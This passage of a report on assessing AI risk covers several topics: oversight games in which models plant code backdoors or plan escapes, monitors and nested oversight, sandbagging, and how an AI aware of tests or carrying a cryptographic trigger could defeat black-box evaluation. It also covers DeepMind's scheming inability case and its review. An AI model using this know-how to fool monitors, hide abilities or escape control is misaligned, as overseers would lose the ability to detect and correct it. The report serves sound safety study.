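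Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the AI under oversight. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the other side's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They could then see how much a gain in general ability improved a model's play on each side.

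In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates a villager each night, while five villagers try to identify that player through discussion and votes. Models with more general ability played both roles better, but the gain was larger for the villagers, who act as overseers.

In **Debate**, the judge acts as the overseer. On the main set of questions, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

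In Backdoor Code, the game closest to the server-code task, one AI adds a hidden malicious function to a program and the other inspects the code. Greater general ability helped the attacker much more than it helped the overseer. The details are less alarming than this overall trend. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because they produced more hidden functions that worked, and their working functions were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

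In **Wargames**, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to prevent it. Both describe their plans to a third AI, the narrator, which decides what happens. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did not. The narrator's habits may explain some of this difference. For example, it introduced the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12 per cent of the games.

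The overseer gained more from general ability in three of the four games. This helps oversight if overseers improve as fast as the AI they watch. In Mafia, for example, giving both sides another 100 points of general ability would help the villagers. But if only the Mafia player improved, the villagers would do worse, and an assessor facing a growing capability gap would be in the same position.

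### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, a trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Such a chain could extend oversight to a much stronger AI, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The chain can help or hurt, depending on which side has the advantage in the game. Suppose that one point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating on either side, and that an overseer and an AI of equal ability are evenly matched. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24 per cent of the time each, so the chain succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the two-step chain about 58 per cent.

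Chains can help far more when the gaps are larger and the overseer has a larger advantage. Engels and colleagues calculated that in some cases the best chain raises the overseer's chance of success from about 5 to about 95 per cent. The results from the four games were much less encouraging. The table shows the researchers' estimates for the best possible chain when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer.

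| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen AI | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. The estimates fall further as the gap widens beyond 400 points.

These figures go beyond the range of the experiments. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no overseer played an opponent 400 points stronger. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to that gap and assumed that neither side would stop improving. They tested single steps and calculated the results of a chain without running one.

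They list further limitations. Multiplying the chances for each step ignores that a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. They instructed the models to act deceptively, but training them to do so would be more realistic. The hidden functions in the code game were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. They assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which answers people like as well as ability.

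The models date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the rates are poor estimates for any current system. But they show that, at least in games like these, trusted oversight can fail most of the time even when the capability gap is modest compared with a "strongly superhuman" one.

### Newer tests of weak overseers

Nobody seems to have repeated the four games with newer models, but several studies have tested parts of the idea. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o agents with 28 played by humans. An AI that tried to identify the Mafia from the conversation did worse on the AI games, which suggests the AI players hid their roles better than people did.

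Monitors with no special training have also had some success. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a standard model watches a conversation in which another AI may be trying to manipulate someone. The monitor significantly reduced the manipulator's success, even though it couldn't see the other AI's private reasoning.

Detecting deception doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had one AI sell a used car to another. The seller had information that the transmission was failing and instructions to hide it. A small third model read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer about deception. The warnings led more buyers to refuse the deal, but weaker buyers often still accepted a bad deal after a warning. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the warnings by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not missed deception. An assessor would need the rate of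 missed deception to compute a risk score.

When the monitor passes its warnings to people, their judgement becomes the weak point. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI was usually but not always right, and asked them to judge its answers. Neither of the two simple forms of help tested gave an overall advantage, although showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

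Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more hopeful study in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. They concluded that the people probably contributed knowledge the AI lacked. That advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more, so success with today's systems may not carry over to strongly superhuman ones.

Some researchers are trying to give weak overseers formal guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the past ones, and a hostile AI has reason to produce cases that differ from them.

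Companies have put little of this research into practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production. Developers do apply control techniques to working agents, but nobody had yet demonstrated a complete safety case based on them.

### Whether the overseers stay trustworthy

Nested oversight assumes that each generation is as trustworthy as the one that checked it. In 2026 David Johnston of the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of how this assumption could fail as AI does more of the work of building AI.

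The model divides this work into cooperative labour, which makes the next generation of AI easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which makes it harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but some cooperative labour also produces uncooperative systems by accident, an effect called leakage. People and cooperative AI find and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI looks for ways to avoid detection.

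If *m* is the amount of detection and repair work built up so far and *e* is the amount of misbehaviour it doesn't reach, the visible share of misbehaviour is

*m* / (*m* + *e*).

Growing automation increases *e* even if no AI is trying to hide anything, because larger and less familiar systems can fail in new ways.

Tests by AI companies suggest that about 2.5 per cent of AI work involves observed misbehaviour. EleutherAI assumes that this is half of all misbehaviour, so it roughly estimates that the uncooperative pool starts at 5 per cent. With the model's central settings, the pool settles at about 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

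Fairly small changes alter this result. The pool stays below 10 per cent if leakage is about half the central estimate, or if uncooperative systems are about 30 per cent less effective at spreading their behaviour. About three times as much monitoring would have the same effect, as would fixing known problems six times faster. But uncooperative systems can take over nearly all the labour if leakage is higher than estimated, or if they find very effective ways to spread their behaviour. Leakage and the effectiveness of spreading matter more than how easily AI can avoid detection.

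Faster repairs help only up to a point, because developers can't fix what they haven't noticed. Even extremely fast repairs leave the pool at about 8 per cent in the central case.

In the model, a clean record also proves little. Across many runs with different settings, 35 per cent stayed below the 10 per cent line. Among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI and human labour became equal, 60 per cent stayed below the line and 40 per cent did not. For every run that stayed below it, there was another that did not, even though observed misbehaviour in the two runs stayed within two percentage points.

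These numbers are closer to a worked example than a forecast. EleutherAI says the evidence for several of the most important settings is weak and better evidence could easily overturn them. The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, which isn't true now. If only a tenth of it is of that kind, the uncooperative pool ends up at about 1.5 per cent.

One of its predictions is that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same old model. This has some support already, as EleutherAI found the pattern in the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. An assessor who declares a monitor trustworthy because it passed this year's audit should therefore expect next year's audit to find misbehaviour that this one missed. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and their working environments so that developers can test them again.

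### The server-code score with a monitor

The server-code task had an invented score of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the company now has a trusted AI monitor read every change before it goes live. If *v* is the chance that the monitor fails to stop a change that would otherwise have caused a catastrophe, the new score is *v*/1,000.

Two numbers determine *v*. Let *t* be the chance that the company is wrong to trust the monitor, in which case the assessor assumes that it lets everything through. Let *n* be the chance that an honest monitor fails to stop the change, because it doesn't recognise the harm or because nobody acts on its warning. Then

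*v* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *n*.

If *n* is 1 in 10 and the monitor is certain to be honest, the score falls to 1 in 10,000, just low enough for the company's rules to permit the task. If *t* is 1 in 100, the score is about 1 in 9,200, which is slightly too high. Even a monitor that caught everything couldn't bring the score below 1 in 100,000 with that much doubt about its honesty.

The assessor has to measure *n* on changes that human reviewers have already passed. Suppose the reviewers and the monitor each catch 90 out of 100 harmful changes, but the monitor catches only three of the ten that the reviewers miss. Then *n* is 7 in 10, and the score falls only to about 1 in 1,400.

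Monitoring has its largest effect when the company repeats the task. Without a monitor, 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, gave a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a monitor catches half of all attempts and the company stops using the AI after the first catch. In the simple model, the overall chance of success is *s* / (*s* + *c*). Here *s* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 1 in 2, so the overall chance is about 0.2 per cent. This holds however many tasks the company assigns, but only if it does stop after the first catch.

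All these benefits depend on how often the monitor recognises harm, which the assessor learns from changes that a red team wrote. If the AI is much better than the red team, *n* could be close to 1 and *c* close to 0. The monitor would then leave the score at 1 in 1,000, which also came from the red team's failed attacks.

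## Whether testing can show that an AI lacks an ability

A monitor's success rate, like a red team's, comes from tests with attackers who may be weaker than the AI under assessment. Assessors could avoid this problem if tests of the AI itself showed that it can't hide a flaw from reviewers. They would then not need a red team as good as the AI at hiding flaws. But an AI that fails a test doesn't necessarily lack the ability. The testers may not have brought it out, or the AI may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

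### What a run of clean results proves

If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The 300 failed attacks on the server code therefore supported a limit of 1 per cent, and a thousand clean results would support a limit of 0.3 per cent. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if a behaviour occurs on 1 input in 1,000, testers need 2,996 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance.

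The rule assumes that the AI is as likely to fail in use as it was in the test. This can be false even if the AI isn't deceiving its testers. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that testers rarely drove in snow, but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. The car may have a long record of safe driving that contains almost no information about this owner's trips.

An AI that recognises tests can behave differently in every one of them than it does outside them, so running more tests may not reveal what it can do. Similarly, if drivers slow down only for speed cameras, a thousand more camera readings would not reveal how fast they drive elsewhere.

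AI systems already notice some tests. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being evaluated in 54 to 80 per cent of cases. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run that included no safety training. Test awareness seems to grow as a by-product of training for other skills.

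Exploiting a test takes much more than noticing it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that the models it evaluated often misjudged a test's purpose. A forum post, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, adds that models act about the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use. The post questions how far this result can be trusted, because the automatic detectors used in such studies proved unreliable.

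### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava calculates how wrong a black-box estimate can be when an AI behaves differently in tests. The calculation compares two AIs. One is safe. The other gives the same answers except on certain inputs, called triggers, where it does harm. The result depends on four quantities:

- *n* is the number of test inputs.
- *ε* is the share of test inputs that are triggers.
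- *δ* is the share of inputs in real use that are triggers.
- *L* is how much more harm the AI does on a trigger than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the testers draw their inputs at random. Whatever method they use to estimate the risk, their average error for at least one of the two AIs will be at least

(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

The second factor is the chance that none of the test inputs is a trigger. When that happens, the two AIs give identical answers, so the testers must give them the same estimate even though their real risks differ by *δL*. An estimate halfway between the two risks would be wrong by half that difference for both AIs. Srivastava's proof uses a cruder step and arrives at a quarter of the difference, so the formula understates the error.

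Suppose 1 in 10,000 test inputs is a trigger, half of the inputs in real use are triggers, and every trigger leads to harm. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that no trigger has come up. If none has, the 3/*n* rule would put the risk below 0.3 per cent, while the unsafe AI's real risk is 50 per cent. By Srivastava's formula, no other analysis of the tests could bring the average error below about 11 percentage points for both AIs. Running 30,000 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger. But if the AI recognises every test, *ε* is zero and no number of tests is enough.

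Testers can also choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava has a separate limit for this case:

average error ≥ (*εL*/4) × (1 − *nε*).

In this case, the triggers are scattered so that every input has the same chance *ε* of being one, however the tester picks it. Inputs in real use have that chance too, so the unsafe AI does much less harm than in the first case. With the same figures, the minimum error is about 1 in 44,000. An error that small would hardly matter for most products, but it is more than 20 times the invented score of 1 in 1,000,000 for proving a theorem.

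Cryptography can make harmful behaviour even harder for testers to find. Srivastava describes an AI that does harm only when an input contains a valid secret code. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has the key and can make every input a trigger, but testers without the key could not find a trigger with any realistic amount of computing. Because somebody has to supply the codes, this fits a planted backdoor better than an AI acting alone. The argument also assumes that testers can't separately run the check that the AI uses to recognise a code.

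These worst-case results show that some possible AI could defeat the tests, not that any existing AI does. They concern an AI's behavior, while a worst-case score depends on its abilities. But an AI can hide an ability in the same way, by using it only when it sees no sign of a test.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

If the AI doesn't behave differently when tested, testers can learn more from tests than the number of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicted how often AI models would do things they hadn't done in tests. A model may refuse every request for instructions to make a poison gas but still have a small probability of answering each one. Jones and colleagues measured that probability for each request and studied how the largest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

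They found that the highest risk rises in a fairly regular pattern as the number of requests grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If the pattern holds, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have about a 1 in 60 chance, although nobody has tested more than 1,000.

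When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The 3/*n* rule would have given only a limit of 1 in 300, which is far too loose to be useful at that scale. But in one set of experiments, the forecasts underestimated the risk from the riskiest request 34 per cent of the time.

The method assumes that requests in real use come from the same source as requests in the test, and that the sample is large enough to show how the extremes behave. Jones and colleagues tried it on increases of up to a thousandfold and did not study what happens when test and use differ. A sandbagging AI deliberately creates such a difference by hiding a dangerous skill during tests. Its probability of showing the skill there would be close to zero, but it would no longer have that reason to hide it in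 use, so the assessor would be extrapolating from results that don't reflect how the AI behaves in use.

### What an evaluator can see

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) traces the difficulty to the evaluator as well as the AI. The theory describes any agent, human or artificial, by the distinctions it can draw. Two inputs belong to the same group if the agent can't tell them apart, so it has to treat every input in a group alike. Together the groups cover all possible inputs, forming what mathematicians call a partition.

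Suppose the inputs are four worked solutions to a sum, one for each combination of final answer (3 or 8) and reasoning (valid or flawed). The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sees two groups, the 3s and the 8s. It then runs what Mahran calls an echo test, in which it sends a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

Three AIs take this test. *P* can read everything but pretends to read only the final answer. *Q* reads only the final answer. *R* reads the reasoning but mistakes an 8 for a 3.

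| Solution sent | *P*'s reply | *Q*'s reply | *R*'s reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
| valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 |

*P* and *Q* pass every time with identical replies, although only *P* can spot flawed reasoning. Mahran calls this emulation from above. An AI that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can ignore any further distinctions it notices, and the evaluator can't tell from its replies that it noticed them.

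*R* fails on both of the 8s. If it answered 8 to everything instead, it would fail on the 3s. This is an example of detection from below. An AI can't fake a distinction it doesn't make, as long as the evaluator tests it on both inputs that it confuses.

A pass sets only a lower bound on the AI's ability. It shows that the AI can tell apart everything the evaluator can, but it can't rule out that the AI can tell apart more.

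A better evaluator helps only partly. Suppose the evaluator also learns to read the reasoning. If *P* cooperates, it passes, and the evaluator discovers that *P* can read reasoning. If *P* keeps pretending, both *P* and *Q* fail on the two flawed solutions, so the evaluator still can't tell *P*'s pretence from *Q*'s real limitation. Mahran proves that no evaluator who relies on behaviour can tell them apart if the imitation is exact, although a better one may catch an imperfect imitation.

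Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that an AI lacks an ability has to assume that the AI cooperated. A worst-case score assumes that it didn't, so testers can't treat the AI's failures as an upper bound on its ability.

The theory is about the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. Someone may see that two chess positions are different without knowing the best move in either. Similarly, an AI that can distinguish safe code from unsafe code may still be bad at sabotage.

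Mahran also proves only that perfect imitation is possible, not that it is easy. To pass for a weaker AI, an AI has to know how the weaker one behaves, including its typical mistakes. Mahran discusses experiments in which Chloe Li and colleagues told models to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2 to 6 per cent when the models didn't know they were being monitored and 16 to 36 per cent when they did. The monitor still caught most of them, but a strongly superhuman AI would probably be much better at pretending.

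The mathematics also relies on simplifying assumptions that perception is exact and that an AI carries nothing over from one test to the next. Detection by a less capable evaluator is guaranteed only if the evaluator tests both inputs in a confused pair, and nobody can test every possible input.

### Google DeepMind's inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that relied on an AI's failures in tests. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming AI could cause such harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both, and lacking either would be enough to rule out such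 harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of the argument. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it in total. Each first read the case alone and listed objections. The team then drew up its own model of the system, worked out how an AI used inside Google could cause harm, and built arguments for why the evidence might not justify the conclusion. For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

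The 11 tests of situational awareness provided much less than 11 separate pieces of evidence, because in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish a job without changing a configuration file. A model could fail all nine by giving up too early or using its tools badly. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably behave in the ways these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack situational awareness in use.

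The reviewers reached a similar verdict on stealth, where they considered only two of the five tests really informative. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging could distort the results, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. The tests also mainly covered the model by itself. In use, other software can give a model memory, tools and information about its surroundings, which can supply some of the awareness it lacked in the tests.

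The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the claim that severe harm requires stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide got past ordinary checks at a point where it could do enormous damage.

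These accidents show that a damaging change doesn't always need much stealth, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophes. The reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of that. Neither accident came close to causing mass deaths or a lasting loss of control over AI. An AI that wanted to cause harm on that scale might have to stay hidden for much longer.

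A more important objection for a strongly superhuman AI is that it might make up for poor stealth with a different superhuman ability. For example, if it writes code that no reviewer can understand, it hardly needs to hide anything. Google DeepMind had already listed this possibility as a weakness in its case. Assessors who make an inability case have to name the abilities an attack would need and test for them, so the case fails if the AI can use an ability they didn't name.

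Barrett and colleagues also note that in other industries, engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can do that through black-box tests alone. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had only published it as research. They consider its shortcomings typical of the field.

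### Training the AI to show what it can do

If an AI might be holding back, testers can try to train it to stop. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models they had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. As Mahran recounts, further training on a few good demonstrations often brought the hidden ability back. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues later found that prompting was enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but that recovering one model's ability to write code required further training.

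Testers can also look for hidden ability by damaging the AI slightly. Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but when the researchers had told a model to underperform, the right amount of noise raised its score in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise probably disrupts the model's attempt to underperform before it destroys the skill.

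Mahran's theorem applies to an AI that stays the same, so it doesn't rule out either method. Retraining an AI or adding noise to it changes the AI, which may then no longer be able to keep up the imitation.

These results make sandbagging look rather fragile, but in most cases the researchers had induced it themselves with an instruction or a little training. They have much less evidence about an AI that holds back for its own reasons. In the closest case, one model, Mistral Large, found a note that gave it an incentive to underperform, and noise raised its accuracy by about half. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tests, because noise can destroy a fragile skill along with the sandbagging.

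Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that training on demonstrations can't bring out a superhuman skill if nobody is able to demonstrate it. For example, if an AI can find a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered, nobody can write the training examples.

Rewarding successful attacks avoids the need for demonstrations, but it works only where somebody can recognise success, and Leike's doubt about retrained copies remains.

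### Predicting ability from earlier models

Assessors might compare the AI with earlier models to avoid relying on its behaviour in a single test. Several AI companies have used a version of this idea in their safety policies. They test for weaker "precursor" skills and, if the model lacks them, assume that the dangerous skill is still some way off.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that nothing guarantees the precursor will appear before the dangerous skill. A single improvement could produce both at the same time, and so could a better way of using an existing model, without any new training. Even if the precursor comes first, the gap may be shorter than the time between two rounds of tests. A record of failure can end quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to compromise the Zero Energy network, but its successors did within months.

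The trend across earlier models is still a useful check on a test result. Suppose three successive models from one company solve 40, 50 and 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, and a larger fourth model solves 20 per cent. The assessor would have good reason to suspect sandbagging or a badly run test. But an AI that knew about the trend could solve 65 per cent and look normal, even if it was able to solve every exercise.

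The earlier scores are also only minimum estimates of what those models could do, so the whole trend line may be too low. The trend gives a best guess, while a worst-case score needs a figure that the AI is very unlikely to exceed. The difference between the two grows as the assessor extends the line further, and for a strongly superhuman AI the line would have to extend well beyond anything people have measured.

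### Assuming that the AI cooperates

An assessor can state that the conclusion assumes the AI cooperated with the tests. This assumption may be reasonable for a weak model that is bad at recognising tests, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve. Any doubt about it limits how low the risk score can go.

Testing may not reveal everything an AI can do, even when the AI is not sandbagging. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that when researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times. There is no suggestion that the model had been sandbagging in the first tests; the testers had not found a good way to use it.

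The model could not have told them about this either, because it had never worked with the better set-up. Mahran's definition of cooperation therefore requires the AI to be willing to pass, to know how the evaluator perceives the inputs, and to use that knowledge.

### Looking inside the AI

Since behaviour alone can't provide the bound, assessors could examine the AI's internal activity. Srivastava analyses a probe, a tool that reads this activity and judges whether an input has set off the harmful behaviour. Let *a* be the share of harmless inputs that the probe labels correctly, and *b* the share of triggers that it labels correctly. Its quality is

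*g* = *a* + *b* − 1,

which is 0 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. To estimate the risk to within an error *r*, with a chance of at most *η* of missing that target, it is enough to collect

(18 / (*g*² × *r*²)) × ln(12/*η*)

samples from tests and the same number from real use.

A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input has a quality of 0.8. To get within 1 percentage point of the true risk with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor would need about 1.5 million samples of each kind. This number doesn't grow when triggers become rarer in tests, which is a big advantage over black-box testing. With the probe, the assessor could find that an AI with a clean test record has a 50 per cent risk in use.

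This method is much less helpful for very low scores. By the same formula, an estimate accurate to 1 in 1,000,000 would take more than 150 trillion samples. The assessor also has to let the AI do some real work to collect the samples from use, and has to measure the probe's accuracy on examples where somebody already knows what the AI was doing.

Like any other evaluator, a probe is limited in what it can detect. If it gives the same reading for two different internal states, Mahran's argument applies to it too, and its failure to find a dangerous skill doesn't show that the skill is absent.

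To rule out a hidden skill, researchers would need a nearly complete account of how the network works, since any part they don't understand might contain it. Two leading research teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

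One of Anthropic's reasons is that black-box methods may be getting worse, since people may learn less from a model's answers and written reasoning as more of its thinking happens without words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

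Tools that inspect an AI's internal activity may be more useful for checking whether it cooperated with a test than for measuring its abilities. If researchers could see that the AI recognised a test, worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one, they would have direct evidence of sandbagging. If they looked for such signs with a reliable tool and found none, they could be more confident that the AI's failures reflected a lack of ability. Lindsey says the worry about black-box methods makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools. A score that relied on them would no longer be purely black-box.

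### When the tests settle nothing

An assessor who can't rule out a dangerous ability has not shown that the AI has it. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10 per cent chance that an AI can hide flaws from reviewers. The AI then fails a test that it would certainly pass if it had the ability and wanted to show it. If an AI with that ability would hide the ability half the time, the chance that this AI has it falls to about 5 per cent. If such an AI would always hide the ability, the chance stays at 10 per cent, but the failure never raises it.

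Under the worst-case assumption, the AI would always hide the ability if it could, so the test leaves the assessor's estimate at the original 10 per cent. That estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as the record of similar models or what developers know about the AI's training. Other experts may reasonably start from 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and the test does not help settle their disagreement.

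Treating poor results as evidence of hiding would also be a mistake. In the example with four solutions, an evaluator who followed that rule would accuse *R*, which is hiding nothing, and clear *P*, which is hiding something. Mahran proves that this happens whenever such an evaluator tries every input, because any AI that really misses a distinction the evaluator draws will fail at least once, while an AI that perfectly imitates the evaluator's level will never fail. Developers of sandbagging detectors can guard against this error by also testing the detectors on AI systems known to be honest and weak.

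## How large a capability gap makes a score meaningless

Because testing can't show that an AI lacks an ability, an assessor has to allow for the AI being better at the attack than the red team was. A small gap may not matter. Suppose a company permits any task with a risk of 1 in 10,000 or lower, and a task scores 1 in 1,000,000. The AI would have to be more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as the red team before the score led to the wrong decision. If the task scored 1 in 20,000, the AI would only have to be more than twice as likely to succeed.

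The amount of extra ability needed to multiply the risk by two or by a hundred depends on the task, and for some tasks no amount is enough.

### Where extra ability stops helping

Engels and colleagues, who ran the four oversight games, describe how skill at one task depends on general ability as a curve with two plateaus. Below some minimum, extra ability doesn't help. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler than average still loses every game of chess. Above the minimum, skill rises with general ability until the player has nothing left to learn, and then the curve is flat again. They use the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has learned to play properly can draw every game, even against a superintelligent opponent.

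On the rising part, the curve is a straight line. If *g* is general ability, *l* the minimum and *D* the skill on the lower plateau, then

skill = *D* + *α* × (*g* − *l*).

The slope *α* is the number of points of skill gained for each additional point of general ability. Engels and colleagues say that skill may not rise linearly with general ability.

The researchers tested the curve on a game called Counting to 21, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because they can always choose a number that, added to the opponent's last move, makes five. AI models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers played the programs against each other. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad. Above that level, the programs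 improved with the models' general ability, and the ratings levelled off once models had found the winning method. The curve fit the weaker models less closely.

On some tasks, the harm an AI can do also reaches a plateau as the AI becomes more capable. Once it can tell which of 16 experiment designs would do the most damage, greater capability can't help it do more harm. A score that assumes the worst choice therefore holds for any capability gap. The same is true of a proof checker with no faults. Writing server code has no obvious plateau, because the AI can write an enormous number of programs and nobody knows what the most harmful one would do.

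The two plateaus are easy to confuse. Suppose a company attacks its own defences with five AI models, each stronger than the last, and all five fail. The defences may have no weakness to find, or all five models may lack the minimum capability the attack requires. In the second case, a sixth, stronger model could succeed, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's successors did on the Zero Energy network. An assessor who claims that a task has reached its upper plateau therefore needs an argument about the task itself, such as a complete list of the possible outputs.

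### The gap in Elo points

Elo ratings give a rough idea of how fast the risk grows on the rising part of the curve. If we treat the attack as a game between the AI and the defences, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Lead of the defences | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1,600 points | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,200 points | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 800 points | about 1 in 100 |
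| 400 points | 1 in 11 |
| none | 1 in 2 |

A score of 1 in 10,000 implies that the defences lead by about 1,600 points. If the AI is 800 points better at the attack than the red team, the lead is only 800 points and the risk is 1 in 100. A gain of about 800 points in the relevant skill therefore raises the risk a hundredfold, and would use up the whole margin of the task that scored 1 in 1,000,000.

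An upper plateau in attacker performance limits how far the score can understate the true risk. If the red team is 200 points short of the most that any attacker could achieve, the true risk is at most about three times the score, however capable the AI is.

The slope converts these points of skill into general ability.

| Slope | General ability needed for a hundredfold rise in risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 points |
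| 1 | 800 points |
| 2 | 400 points |

The models in the oversight games spanned 274 points of general ability. A gap of that size would multiply the risk by about 2 at a slope of 0.5, by 5 at a slope of 1 and by 23 at a slope of 2. A gap that is harmless for one task could therefore make the score for another meaningless.

These figures assume that the defences stay the same. If AI systems run the defences, the defences can improve too, perhaps at a different rate. Suppose the slope is 2 for attackers and 1 for defenders. If both sides gain 800 points of general ability, the attackers gain 1,600 points of skill and the defenders gain 800. The risk then rises a hundredfold, although the gap in general ability hasn't changed.

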